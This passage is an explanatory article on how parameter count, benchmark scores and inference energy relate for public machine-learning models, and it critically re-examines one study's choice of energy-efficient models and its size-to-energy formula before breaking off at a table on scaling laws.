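# Energy use and performance of public machine-learning models: what parameter count tells us and how to choose an efficient model

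## What is compared: models, scores, size and energy

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers it has learned from examples, called parameters, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. In an image classifier, the parameters determine how a grid of pixels turns into a label such as "cat", and in a language model they determine which piece of text is likely to come next. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. The image classifier AlexNet had about 65 million parameters, and the largest language models now have trillions (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, *Small is Sufficient*, 2025).

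Anyone can download thousands of trained models for free, and people mostly choose among them by test score. The amount of electricity a model uses to reach its score is much harder to find out.

### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters. A computer runs the model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the parameters a little each time to improve the outputs. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

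A developer trains a model once but users run it many times, so a widely used system eventually consumes more energy in inference than in training, as Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) point out in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024) cite supporting company figures in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy in 2019–2021 to inference and 40% to training, while Meta allocated 70% of its AI power capacity to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. These are company-wide totals, and a model that few people use may never consume as much energy in inference as it did in training. From here on, "energy" means inference energy unless the text says otherwise.

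### What hubs and leaderboards record

A model hub is a public site that stores trained models for download. Hugging Face has been the main one since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The analyst firm theCUBE Research put the number of public models on Hugging Face at 2.96 million in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. Models whose parameters are public in this way are called "open-weight" models, and they matter here because outsiders can run them and measure their energy use.

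Each model on the hub has a page called a model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation asks uploaders to describe the model's task, intended uses and limits, training data and evaluation results. An evaluation result is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or images with a fixed marking rule. In one example from the documentation, the language model Yi-34B scores 64.59 on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions. That score is an accuracy, but a score can also be another measure, such as a rating based on which of two answers people prefer. A model's score on the benchmark for its task is called its utility. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by utility, sometimes with the parameter count in another column.

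The hub also counts downloads, and da Silva Barros and colleagues use the count to estimate how popular each model is. The estimate is rough because, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* page, the hub counts every request to its servers for certain files, by default a small configuration file. A test script that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time, while a company that fetches a model once adds only one, even if it then uses the model to answer a million questions. Downloads are also very unevenly spread, with 1.5% of repositories accounting for 99.2% of them, according to theCUBE Research.

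Model cards rarely report energy use. The closest figure is an optional estimate of the carbon emitted in training, which Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model* describes as the power the chips drew, multiplied by the training time and by the carbon the local grid emits per unit of electricity. The estimate doesn't cover the energy used to run the model, and it can be small even for a model that took a lot of electricity to train, if that electricity came from hydropower. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, found the estimate in fewer than 0.2% of repositories.

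### Power and energy

The unit of energy is the joule (J). Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and its unit is the watt (W). One watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 300 W for ten seconds uses 3,000 J. Electricity bills and batteries use a bigger unit, the watt-hour (Wh), which is the energy of one watt for one hour, or 3,600 J.

*From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports that a language model with 12 billion parameters, running on a small computer board, used 943 J (0.262 Wh) to produce one answer. At that rate, a 50 Wh battery powering nothing else would last for about 190 answers.

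Power and energy are easy to mix up, and the mistake matters. A chip with a high power draw can use less energy per task than a chip with a low one, if it finishes much sooner. Yang and colleagues write the relation for image models as follows:

images per second × joules per image = joules per second = watts

If a chip draws 300 W while running a model that labels 1,500 images a second, it uses 0.2 J per image. If a second model runs on the same chip, also at 300 W, but labels only 150 images a second, the chip uses 2 J per image.

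### Energy per image, token, answer and correct answer

The natural unit for an image classifier is energy per image, since each image gets one label. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an answer can be ten tokens long or ten thousand. Energy per token is the energy used over some period divided by the number of tokens generated in that period. Energy per answer is the energy per token multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer.

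A model's energy use per answer can change much more between tasks than its energy use per token. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, on ordinary conversation and on hard problems that it worked through step by step. In conversation, the average answer had 627 tokens and used 0.151 J per token, or about 95 J in total. On the problems, the average answer had 7,035 tokens and used 0.312 J per token, or about 2,192 J in total. Energy per token roughly doubled, while energy per answer rose 23-fold.

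Neither quantity accounts for whether the answer was right. Energy per correct answer does, because it divides the total energy for a test by the number of questions the model got right. A model that spends 100 J per answer and is right half the time uses 200 J per correct answer. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports values from 1.5 to 50 Wh among models that all scored above 80%. The minimum score matters because a poor model can use less energy per correct answer than a good one. A model that spends 1 J per answer and is right 10% of the time uses 10 J per correct answer, while one that spends 20 J and is right 90% of the time uses about 22 J. Few people would want the first model, because nine in ten of its answers are wrong and the user may not know which. For this reason, Yang and Armour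 keep score and energy separate in their main comparison.

### Settings that change the energy of the same model

**Dense and mixture-of-experts models.** A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so it uses only a fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, for that token. Model names often give both numbers. For example, "30B A3B" means 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The inactive parameters still take up chip memory, so a very large model may need several chips just to fit.

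**Batch size.** A modern chip can do far more arithmetic at once than a single request needs, so operators process many requests together. The number processed together is the batch size. A bigger batch raises the chip's power, but it raises output faster, so energy per token falls until the chip is fully busy or its memory is full. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Some tests use a batch size of one, while others use saturated serving, in which a constant queue of requests keeps the chip as full as possible. A figure from one kind of test is a poor estimate for the other.

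**Reasoning mode.** Many language models have a reasoning mode, also called thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. This often raises scores on hard problems. The model generates these steps as ordinary tokens, which use energy even when the user never sees them.

**Output budget.** Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may generate per answer. If a model hits the cap before it reaches its conclusion, Yang and Armour mark the answer wrong, as a user would. A higher cap can therefore raise both the score and the energy use, and the score of a model that reasons at length depends on the cap as well as the model.

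### Measurement boundaries

Energy figures also depend on which equipment they count, and there are three common choices.

The narrowest boundary for measuring energy covers only the accelerator chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. Researchers like it because many GPUs have a built-in power sensor. A boundary around the whole server adds the central processor (CPU), the main memory, the fans and the losses in the power supply. A data-centre boundary adds cooling, power distribution and, in some accounts, idle machines kept ready in case demand rises.

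Yang and Armour measure energy at the chip, but they also cite Google's figures for its own production systems, where total energy was about 1.7 times that of the active chips. At that ratio, a chip-level figure of 100 J becomes a total of about 170 J. Chung and colleagues, who also measure at the chip, put accelerators at 50–70% of data-centre energy, which is consistent with Google's ratio. Multiplying every chip-level figure by 1.7 would still be a mistake, because the ratio comes from one company's systems and would be higher in a half-empty server room.

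Which components are measured matters on small devices too. On the board used in *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception*, the GPU drew 29.7 W and the CPU 8.1 W while the model was taking in an image. Measuring only the GPU would have missed about a fifth of their combined power.

### The Pareto frontier

Once each model has a score and an energy figure, some can be ruled out on those two measures. A model is ruled out if another scores at least as well, uses no more energy, and is better on at least one of the two. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier. The five models below are invented.

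| Model | Parameters | Score | Energy per answer | On the score–energy frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 billion | 60% | 40 J | Yes |
| B | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 74% | 90 J | Yes |
| C | 8 billion, reasoning mode on | 73% | 300 J | No |
| D | 32 billion | 82% | 350 J | Yes |
| E | 120 billion | 84% | 1,400 J | Yes |

Model C is the only model in the table off the frontier, because B scores a point higher for less than a third of the energy. Most leaderboards don't list energy. If a reader used parameter count as a stand-in, C would be on the frontier, since only A is smaller and A scores 13 points lower. The reader would then see C as an efficient alternative to B, although C uses more than three times the energy.

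The frontier depends on which models are in the comparison. Add a model F that scores 83% for 300 J, and D drops off.

It also doesn't settle which model to choose, because A, B, D and E are all on it. Studies commonly pick out two models. The best-performing model has the highest utility, and here that is E. The energy-efficient model has nearly the same utility but uses much less energy, so choosing it requires a rule for what counts as "nearly". If the rule is to choose the model that uses the least energy among those within three points of the best, the answer is D. If the margin is ten points, the answer is B. If the rule is to choose the highest score per joule, the answer is A, which is wrong 40% of the time. Da Silva Barros and colleagues label both kinds of model on every benchmark they study, but they choose the energy-efficient model by balancing a high score against a low parameter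 count, not against measured energy.

### How the question arose

The ImageNet challenge, a contest to label photographs, drove much of the progress in image recognition in the early 2010s. Entrants competed on accuracy, regardless of running time. Some teams ran several copies of a network on several crops of each photograph and averaged the results, which raised the score but multiplied the computation.

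Canziani, Culurciello and Paszke (2016), in *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications*, compared 14 of these networks under the same conditions. They used accuracies for a single crop of each photograph, because changing the number of crops reversed the ranking of two well-known networks. They ran all 14 on the same small computer board and recorded memory, parameters, arithmetic operations, time and power. Small gains in accuracy required a lot of extra time. Parameter count was a poor guide to accuracy. The VGG networks had the most parameters and needed the most computation, but newer designs with far fewer parameters were more accurate.

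Canziani and colleagues found that the board, when fully busy, drew about 11.8 W more than at idle, whichever network it ran. They concluded that a battery-powered device could use the slowest network that met its needs. That works if the board is busy all the time anyway. Otherwise the slower network uses more energy per image, because the board draws the same power for longer instead of falling back to its idle draw of 1.3 W.

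The wider argument came three years later. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, which also appeared in a computing journal in 2020, used "Red AI" for research that buys better accuracy with more computation, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without raising the computational cost. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each one presented as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers from one conference, 80% from another and 75% from the third. They also broke down the cost of a published result R:

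Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of experiments the researchers ran to tune the model. Only E applies to inference, and it recurs with every query.

Schwartz and colleagues wanted papers to report efficiency beside accuracy, measured by the number of arithmetic operations, which anyone can calculate without a meter. They argued against measuring electricity use because it depends on the hardware, so two laboratories with different chips could not compare their models fairly. They rejected parameter count because models of similar size can do very different amounts of work. AlexNet has more parameters than the later network ResNet but needs far fewer operations. Counting operations ignores memory use, as they acknowledged, and does not measure how well a chip is being used.

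They also complained that leaderboards reported accuracy but not resource use. Some public energy ratings now exist, but Yang and Armour wrote in October 2026 that conventional leaderboards still show differences in capability without showing the energy used.

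## Leaderboard records: how scores rise with parameter count

Many leaderboards list parameter counts beside scores, so researchers can study how scores rise with parameter count without running any models. Da Silva Barros and colleagues did this for 14 tasks, then picked an energy-efficient model for each task and calculated how much electricity it would save. The scores and parameter counts come from public records, but the energy figures are based on far fewer measurements, which they extended with a formula.

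### Tasks and leaderboards

They selected tasks by usage, keeping every task whose models had more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face. These eleven tasks account for over 22 billion downloads, or 97.3% of the hub's total. They then added mathematical reasoning and code generation, which are kinds of text generation, and text clustering, which groups texts with similar content.

| Task | Leaderboard or dataset | What the score measures |
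|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Open LLM Leaderboard; Chatbot Arena | Correct answers to test questions; people's votes between two answers |
| Mathematical reasoning | NPHardEval | Sorting over 900 computing problems by difficulty class |
| Code generation | BigCode Leaderboard | Whether the generated programs work |
| Text classification, text clustering | MTEB | Agreement with known labels or groups |
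| Translation | WMT English–German | Word sequences shared with a reference translation (the BLEU score) |
| Image classification | ImageNet | Share of photographs labelled correctly |
| Object detection | COCO | Precision in finding and naming objects |
| Image segmentation | ADE20K | Labelling of every pixel in a picture |
| Speech recognition | Open ASR Leaderboard | Share of words transcribed wrongly |
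| Audio classification | ARCH | Labelling of sounds, music and speech |
| Text to image | GenAI | Rating from about 8,000 votes between pairs of images |
| Image and text to text | MMMU | Correct answers to college exam questions |
| Time series forecasting | ETTh1 | Prediction of readings from electricity transformers |

Most of these leaderboards are on Hugging Face. The scores for translation, segmentation, forecasting and part of image classification came from Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and ranked results by benchmark.

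Some leaderboards had no parameter counts, so for forecasting, da Silva Barros and colleagues looked up the sizes in the original papers. The developers of closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini don't publish sizes, so the study uses estimates from EcoLogits, a tool for estimating the energy use of AI models. These estimates affect mathematical reasoning, answering questions about images, and one of the two text-generation leaderboards.

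### The shape of the curves

Plots of model utility against parameter count, made for every leaderboard, repeatedly showed the same shape. Extra parameters bring large gains among small models, but the gains then shrink, and the curve is nearly flat among the largest models.

How soon the curve flattens depends on the task. In translation, going from a 738-million-parameter model to an 11-billion-parameter one raises the BLEU score from 32.0 to 32.1. In mathematical reasoning, doubling the parameters from 7 to 14 billion raises the score from 18.2 to 22.3. In image classification, speech recognition and audio classification, the best scores rise least with size among large models. In image classification, accuracy on ImageNet also levelled off over time, after climbing quickly until about 2021, although developers kept releasing models of all sizes.

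The leaderboard curves combine models built by different teams, in different years, with different training data, so their slope doesn't show how much one model's score would rise if its developer added parameters. A small model from 2024 can score as high as a large one from 2021 because it is newer. This isn't a problem for someone choosing among existing models.

Errors in the estimated sizes are a smaller worry. If a closed model's true size is three times the estimate, its point moves sideways, and a flat part of the curve stays flat. But the bend could move a lot.

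Flatness also depends on the test. By mid-2024, the scores of the best models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were bunching near the top, and its team switched to harder benchmarks that June. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the new version under a heading about making the leaderboard "steep again". The switch changed the curve for the same models. When a leaderboard is flat at the top, its questions may no longer separate good models from better ones, and a user with harder questions may still notice the difference.

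### Four stages of a task

Da Silva Barros and colleagues describe the development of a task in four stages.

In the first stage, each larger model is clearly better than the last, and most people use models far behind the best. Mathematical reasoning and answering questions about images are classed as being in this stage.

In the second stage, large and accurate models exist but few people use them. Text classification is the main example. The best model has 8 billion parameters, but the most downloaded is BERT, a much smaller model that Google released in 2018. BERT's utility is 30% lower than the best model's.

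In the third stage, the gains from size are small, people use the best model unless it is too big for them, and developers are starting to release small models that perform nearly as well. Speech recognition is at this stage. Most users run a large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, although far smaller versions exist.

By the fourth stage, small models perform well and are popular. In image classification, the typical case, compact models such as MobileNetV3 are widely used.

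The stages help in guessing where savings are available. The second and third offer the most, because good small models exist or soon will, and people haven't moved to them. In the first stage a smaller model loses too much accuracy, and in the fourth many people have already switched. Da Silva Barros and colleagues describe the stages but give no numerical threshold for when a task moves from one to the next. They also observed most tasks at only one point in time, so only image classification has a history long enough to show the whole sequence. They place text-to-image generation between the second and third stages.

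### Which models people download

On each plot, the size of a model's point shows its popularity, measured by monthly Hugging Face downloads for open-weight models and by visits to the website that offers them for closed models. The GPT-4 family drew over three billion visits a month, but visits can't be converted into downloads, so point sizes aren't comparable between open-weight and closed models.

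The most popular models were often not the best available at their size. Da Silva Barros and colleagues attribute this to habit, name recognition and limited hardware. Developers download GPT-2, a small text generator from 2019, because it fits on ordinary machines, while the general public uses very large models through a browser.

Another explanation is that much of this popularity comes from automated downloads. Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal records, found that models from before 2023 get a disproportionate share of raw downloads because outdated automatic software keeps fetching them. The serving program vLLM, for example, downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests. To get closer to real use, they counted one download per user per day, and their popularity rankings included only downloads within a year of a model's release. Under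 the one-year limit, today's downloads of BERT and GPT-2 would not count. Da Silva Barros and colleagues used the public monthly counts without such a filter.

Small models lead in downloads by every count, though the margin depends on which models are included. TheCUBE Research found that, among repositories that declare a size, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1%. These repositories include classifiers and other small tools. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that the most downloaded model in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads. The model turns sentences into lists of numbers for search and can't hold a conversation.

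In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) studied only text-generating language models, about 1,500 in all. Models under 10 billion parameters accounted for around 75% of downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone accounted for a third. They warn that automated tests inflate download counts for small models in particular.

In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, while the mean was 20.8 billion (Hugging Face, 2026). The median had barely changed from 326 million in 2023, but the mean had risen 25-fold from 827 million. A minority of very large models caused that rise, so the mean can mislead as a guide to the size of a typical model.

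### The rule for picking the efficient model

To pick the energy-efficient model for each task, da Silva Barros and colleagues first define efficiency as

efficiency = utility ÷ number of parameters

and then choose the model with the highest efficiency among those that lose less than 5% of the best model's utility.

The 5% is relative to the best model's score. If the best image classifier labels 90% of photographs correctly, the rule allows any model above 85.5%, so the number of wrong labels could rise from 10 in a hundred to over 14.

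Dividing by size heavily favours tiny models, because sizes on a leaderboard can differ a thousandfold while scores rarely differ by more than a factor of two or three. Without the 5% limit, the smallest model on the list would usually have the highest ratio, however bad it was. With the limit, two models that both pass can differ in utility by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so the larger one can have the higher ratio only if it is less than about 5% larger. The rule therefore selects the smallest model within 5% of the best, unless one of nearly the same size has a higher ratio.

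For four tasks (text to image, image and text to text, speech recognition and object detection) they found no model that met the limit. The best-performing model always meets it, so they must mean that no smaller model did. For these tasks they took the most efficient model and accepted a larger performance loss, 18.2% at worst. As stated, this fallback sets no minimum performance, so a reader who applied it literally could end up with a very poor model.

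### The chosen pairs

The next table gives the two models for each task. The losses and savings are calculated from the scores and energy figures that da Silva Barros and colleagues list. Where they round scores to one decimal place on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is too uncertain to state.

| Task | Parameters, efficient / best | Utility, efficient / best | Utility lost | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
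| Text generation | 8B / 73B | 0.6 / 0.6 | – | 77%* |
| Mathematical reasoning | 7B / 14B | 18.2 / 22.3 | 18.4% | 36%* |
| Code generation | 7B / 33B | 55.1 / 55.8 | 1.3% | 64%* |
| Text classification | 435M / 8B | 86.7 / 90.4 | 4.1% | 55% |
| Text clustering | 435M / 8B | 56.7 / 58.5 | 3.1% | 55% |
| Translation | 738M / 11B | 32.0 / 32.1 | 0.3% | 75% |
| Image classification | 21M / 305M | 0.9 / 0.9 | – | 65% |
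| Object detection | 49M / 219M | 0.5 / 0.6 | – | 50% |
| Image segmentation | 223M / 1B | 60.8 / 62.9 | 3.3% | 61% |
| Speech recognition | 73M / 1B | 29.5 / 33.3 | 11.4% | 81%* |
| Audio classification | 94M / 315M | 55.0 / 58.3 | 5.7% | 49% |
| Text to image | 3B / 3B | 1056.4 / 1123.0 | 5.9% | 18% |
| Image and text to text | 8B / 40B | 51.2 / 55.2 | 7.2% | 72% |
| Time series forecasting | 616K / 14M | 0.6 / 0.6 | – | 93% |

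*At least one of the two energy figures appears to be an estimate (see below).

Translation is the clearest case for the smaller model. The large version of Google's T5 has 738 million parameters and the biggest has 11 billion, about 15 times as many. The smaller model scores 32.0 BLEU and the bigger one 32.1, a difference few readers of the translations would notice. The smaller model's efficiency is 43.4 BLEU points per billion parameters, against 2.9 for the bigger one. It used 111 J on the test sentence, 75% less than the bigger one's 442 J.

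The results for speech recognition are less clear. The efficient model is a small English-only Whisper, and the best-performing one is Nvidia's Canary, which is about 14 times larger. Da Silva Barros and colleagues write that Canary improves utility by only 7.8%, but their own scores of 29.5 and 33.3 imply a loss of 11.4% from switching from Canary to Whisper. It is also unclear what the scores measure. The leaderboard ranks models by the share of words they get wrong, which falls as models improve, so they must have converted it into a score that rises, and the percentage lost depends on that conversion.

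The text-to-image scores have a similar problem because they are Elo ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Under the usual formula, a gap of 67 points means that people prefer the better model's picture in about 59% of comparisons. The 5.9% loss in the table comes from dividing that gap by a rating of 1,123. If the organisers had added 1,000 to every rating, the loss would be about 3% and the pair would pass the 5% limit, even though the pictures would be the same.

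There are other discrepancies. Mathematical reasoning and audio classification both lose more than 5%, but they aren't among the four exceptions. The stated saving for image classification is 69.6%, but the listed energy figures give 65.3%. None of these would overturn the general finding, but it's worth recomputing the result for a single task before quoting it.

Averaged over all tasks, with each task weighted by its downloads, the energy-efficient models use 65.8% less energy than the best-performing ones and lose 3.9% of utility. The weighting makes only a modest difference, since a plain average of the savings in the table is about 61%. Both figures assume that everyone starts out on the best-performing model. Many people don't, so they would save less. In slides from a 2025 workshop, da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated a saving of 37.9% for image classification after allowing for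 the models people download now. Their estimate of a 27.8% cut for all AI use also starts from present-day use.

### Estimating energy from size

The energy figures come from CarbonTracker, a program that reads the power sensors built into the GPU and the CPU. In a check on 54 models, its readings differed by 3.42% on average from those of a power meter attached to the computer. The largest text generator in this check had 1.6 billion parameters, while the ones in the table have 7 billion or more.

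They could not run every model on every leaderboard, and some were too big for their hardware, so they looked for a formula. In a separate test they ran image classifiers, speech recognisers and text generators of many sizes on one server with an Nvidia A40 GPU. They give the total as 241 models, though the breakdown of 213, 17 and 14 adds up to 244. When they plotted energy against size with both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points fell roughly along a straight line for each task. A straight line on such axes is a power law:

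log₁₀ E = a × log₁₀ P + b, which is the same as E = 10^b × P^a

Here E is the energy of the test run, P is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants for the task. The exponent a measures how fast energy grows with size. At a = 1, doubling the parameters would double the energy. The values of a ranged from 0.27 to 0.84 across tasks, with a median of 0.59, so energy grew more slowly than size in every task.

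This limits how much energy a smaller model can save. Halving the parameters multiplies the energy by 0.5^a. At the median exponent, that is 0.5^0.59 ≈ 0.66, a saving of about 34%, compared with 50% if energy were proportional to parameter count. The saving is 17% at the bottom of the range and 44% at the top. Halving the energy at the median exponent requires a model about 3.2 times smaller. The large savings in the table come from much larger reductions in size, often tenfold or more.

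### How many models each curve rests on

The description of the method suggests that da Silva Barros and colleagues fitted each task's line to just two models, the energy-efficient one and the best-performing one. Their published numbers bear this out. For text classification, the two models used 5,824.7 J at 435 million parameters and 12,832.5 J at 8 billion:

a = log(12,832.5 ÷ 5,824.7) ÷ log(8,000 ÷ 435) ≈ 0.27

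That is the bottom of the published range. The same calculation for the time series pair gives 0.84, the top of the range. If we leave out text to image and count the language-model tasks once, the median over the ten remaining pairs is 0.59, which matches the published median.

A straight line passes through any two points exactly, so a line fitted to two models has zero error even if it would predict other models badly. If the larger text classifier has an unusually energy-efficient design, the low exponent reflects that design, and the formula then applies the same exponent to every other text classifier on the leaderboard. The test on more than 200 image classifiers is much better evidence that energy use generally rises with size, but it doesn't determine the exponent for translation or forecasting.

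The problem is worst for the text-to-image pair. Both models have about 3 billion parameters, so size can hardly explain why one used 18% less energy than the other. The slope of a line through these two points depends almost entirely on other differences between the models. The pair is also an odd choice because da Silva Barros and colleagues elsewhere name Playground v2.5, their best-performing model for this task, as one of the efficient small models.

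Five of the energy figures have an asterisk and look like outputs of the formula. Two of them are the figures for mathematical reasoning. One model in that pair is twice the size of the other, and an exponent of about 0.65, which fits the other text generators, gives a saving of 36% for that difference. The 36% saving therefore adds no information beyond the parameter counts. In the other three starred tasks, the best-performing model's figure appears to be an estimate and the efficient model's a measurement. Text clustering reuses the text-classification pair, so nine distinct pairs remain in which both figures seem to be measurements.

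### What the test runs contained

Each test was a short, fixed job. Text generators got one prompt, which asked for a 50-token story about a world where people and AI coexist. Translation models got one short sentence, and segmentation models got one picture. Image classifiers got 500 small images, and text classifiers got 10,000 film reviews. The energy figures are totals for these different amounts of work, so they can be used to compare the two models within a task, but not models from different tasks.

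Short runs also miss much of what happens in practice. Sending one prompt at a time leaves a large GPU mostly idle, and always requesting 50 tokens leaves out differences in answer length, which Chung and colleagues found can change a single model's energy per answer more than 20-fold.

The text-generation figures are also hard to reconcile with the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model used 8,035 J. If it stopped after 50 tokens, it used about 160 J per token, roughly a thousand times the 0.151 J that Chung and colleagues measured for a model four times its size in ordinary conversation. Part of the gap exists because the test ran one request at a time on an older chip and included the CPU's energy use. The model probably also wrote far more than 50 tokens, or the measurement included the energy used to load it. If the same was true of both models in a pair, the percentage saving may still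 be about right, but the joule figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how much energy an answer uses.

The pairs in which both models have measured figures support the central observation that, in most mature tasks, a model several times smaller than the best one scored within a few percent of it and used around half the energy or less on the same job. The evidence for any particular exponent is much weaker.

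### What has become of the leaderboards

Anyone repeating the study will find that several of its sources have closed or changed. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) recounts that Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut the site down in July 2025. Users found out when the address began redirecting to GitHub, which the forum user cqsyf dated to 26 July in *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub*, having found no advance notice. The old rankings survive as a frozen data archive, so researchers can check past scores but not see new models.

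The Open LLM Leaderboard has closed too, after evaluating over 11,000 models since 2023. In March 2025 the Hugging Face user burtenshaw declared it retired and pointed readers to leaderboards run by other groups. The leaderboard had two versions with different questions, and it is unclear which one the study used. The study's reference list cites the first, which Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* preserves. But the study describes tests that include formatting instructions and high-school mathematics, which fits the second version, begun in June 2024.

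Scores depend on the version of the leaderboard. In February 2025, Hugging Face re-marked 3,751 submissions to the second version because the marking program had rejected correct mathematical answers over their formatting. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average on the mathematics benchmark rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places. Under a rule that excludes any model more than 5% below the best, a correction of that size can add a model to the list of candidates or remove it, even though its parameters are unchanged.

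Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is still running and has released the full history of its rankings as a public dataset. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) presents evidence that some companies tested models on it privately and published only selected results. When a company reports only the best of several versions, its score is partly luck. The paper also finds that makers of closed models got more of Arena's data than makers of open ones, which helps them tune their models to its voters' preferences. Both effects would raise the scores of some closed models relative to the open-weight models that outsiders can measure.

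In May 2026, Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, announced a revival of Papers with Code, with about 3,000 results so far (*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026). The speech leaderboard now shows transcription speed alongside word error rate, and the object-detection leaderboard includes frames per second. Speed is a closer guide to energy use than parameter count is, since energy is power multiplied by time, but a reader would still need to know which chip ran the test and how much power it drew.

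## Why gains shrink with size, and why smaller models catch up

The leaderboard curves flatten because extra parameters reduce a model's prediction errors by less and less, and because the best models are already close to the maximum score on most benchmarks. The formulas below for how errors shrink come mainly from experiments on language models, so they are less certain for photographs or speech.

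### Loss and parameter count

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical p of about 10%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With plenty of training text, the loss followed a power law:

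L(N) = (N_c ÷ N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens into numbers, and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 at 100 million parameters, 2.68 at 200 million, 2.55 at 400 million and 2.42 at 800 million.

Doubling a model from 100 to 200 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.145. Doubling it from 400 to 800 million lowers the loss by nearly as much, 0.131, but adds four times as many parameters. Halving the loss would require multiplying the parameter count by about 9,000.

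Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening up to their largest model, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later formulas include a minimum loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local fit whose slope can change between size ranges, so extrapolating far beyond the sizes already trained is risky.

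### Training data has to grow too

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any extra training computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and by 2022 most of the largest dense language models, with 175 to 530 billion parameters, had each been trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

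Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was too little. They trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computation should pay for about 3.2 times as much of each. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss of an ideal model, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The term with N is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the term with D is the loss added by training on too few tokens.

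Suppose E is 1.8, each penalty is 0.2, and doubling N or D cuts its penalty by a fifth. The loss starts at 2.2. Doubling the parameters lowers it to 2.16, and doubling the training tokens as well lowers it to 2.12. Adding parameters without adding data never lowers the loss below 2.0.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was over 7 points higher than Gopher. It also needs about a quarter of the arithmetic per token.

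The two studies disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues trained every model on the same long schedule and estimated shorter runs by reading off the loss partway through. A run planned to be short would have ended with a lower loss. Many of their models were also very small. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other teams have since confirmed that tokens and parameters should grow at roughly equal rates, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is of higher quality.

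Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards training smaller models on more data, because inference cost has become a bigger concern than training cost. According to a table from the research group Epoch AI, Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, which is 29 tokens per parameter for the larger model and 286 for the smaller. The table gives 554 for Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1 times a year since 2022.

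The small models on a recent leaderboard have usually had far more training per parameter than the large ones, and this alone makes the curve of performance against size look flatter than the power law predicts.

### From loss to benchmark score

Leaderboards rank models by score, which doesn't rise steadily as loss falls. Xiao and colleagues modelled the relationship as an S-shaped curve. The score stays near chance while the loss is high, then climbs as the loss falls, and levels off near its maximum.

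The table below uses invented numbers for a multiple-choice test with four options. Each doubling of size cuts the loss L by 5%, and the score is 25 + 70 ÷ (1 + e^(8(L − 2.5))), so guessing earns 25% and the maximum is 95%.

| Parameters | Loss | Score | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
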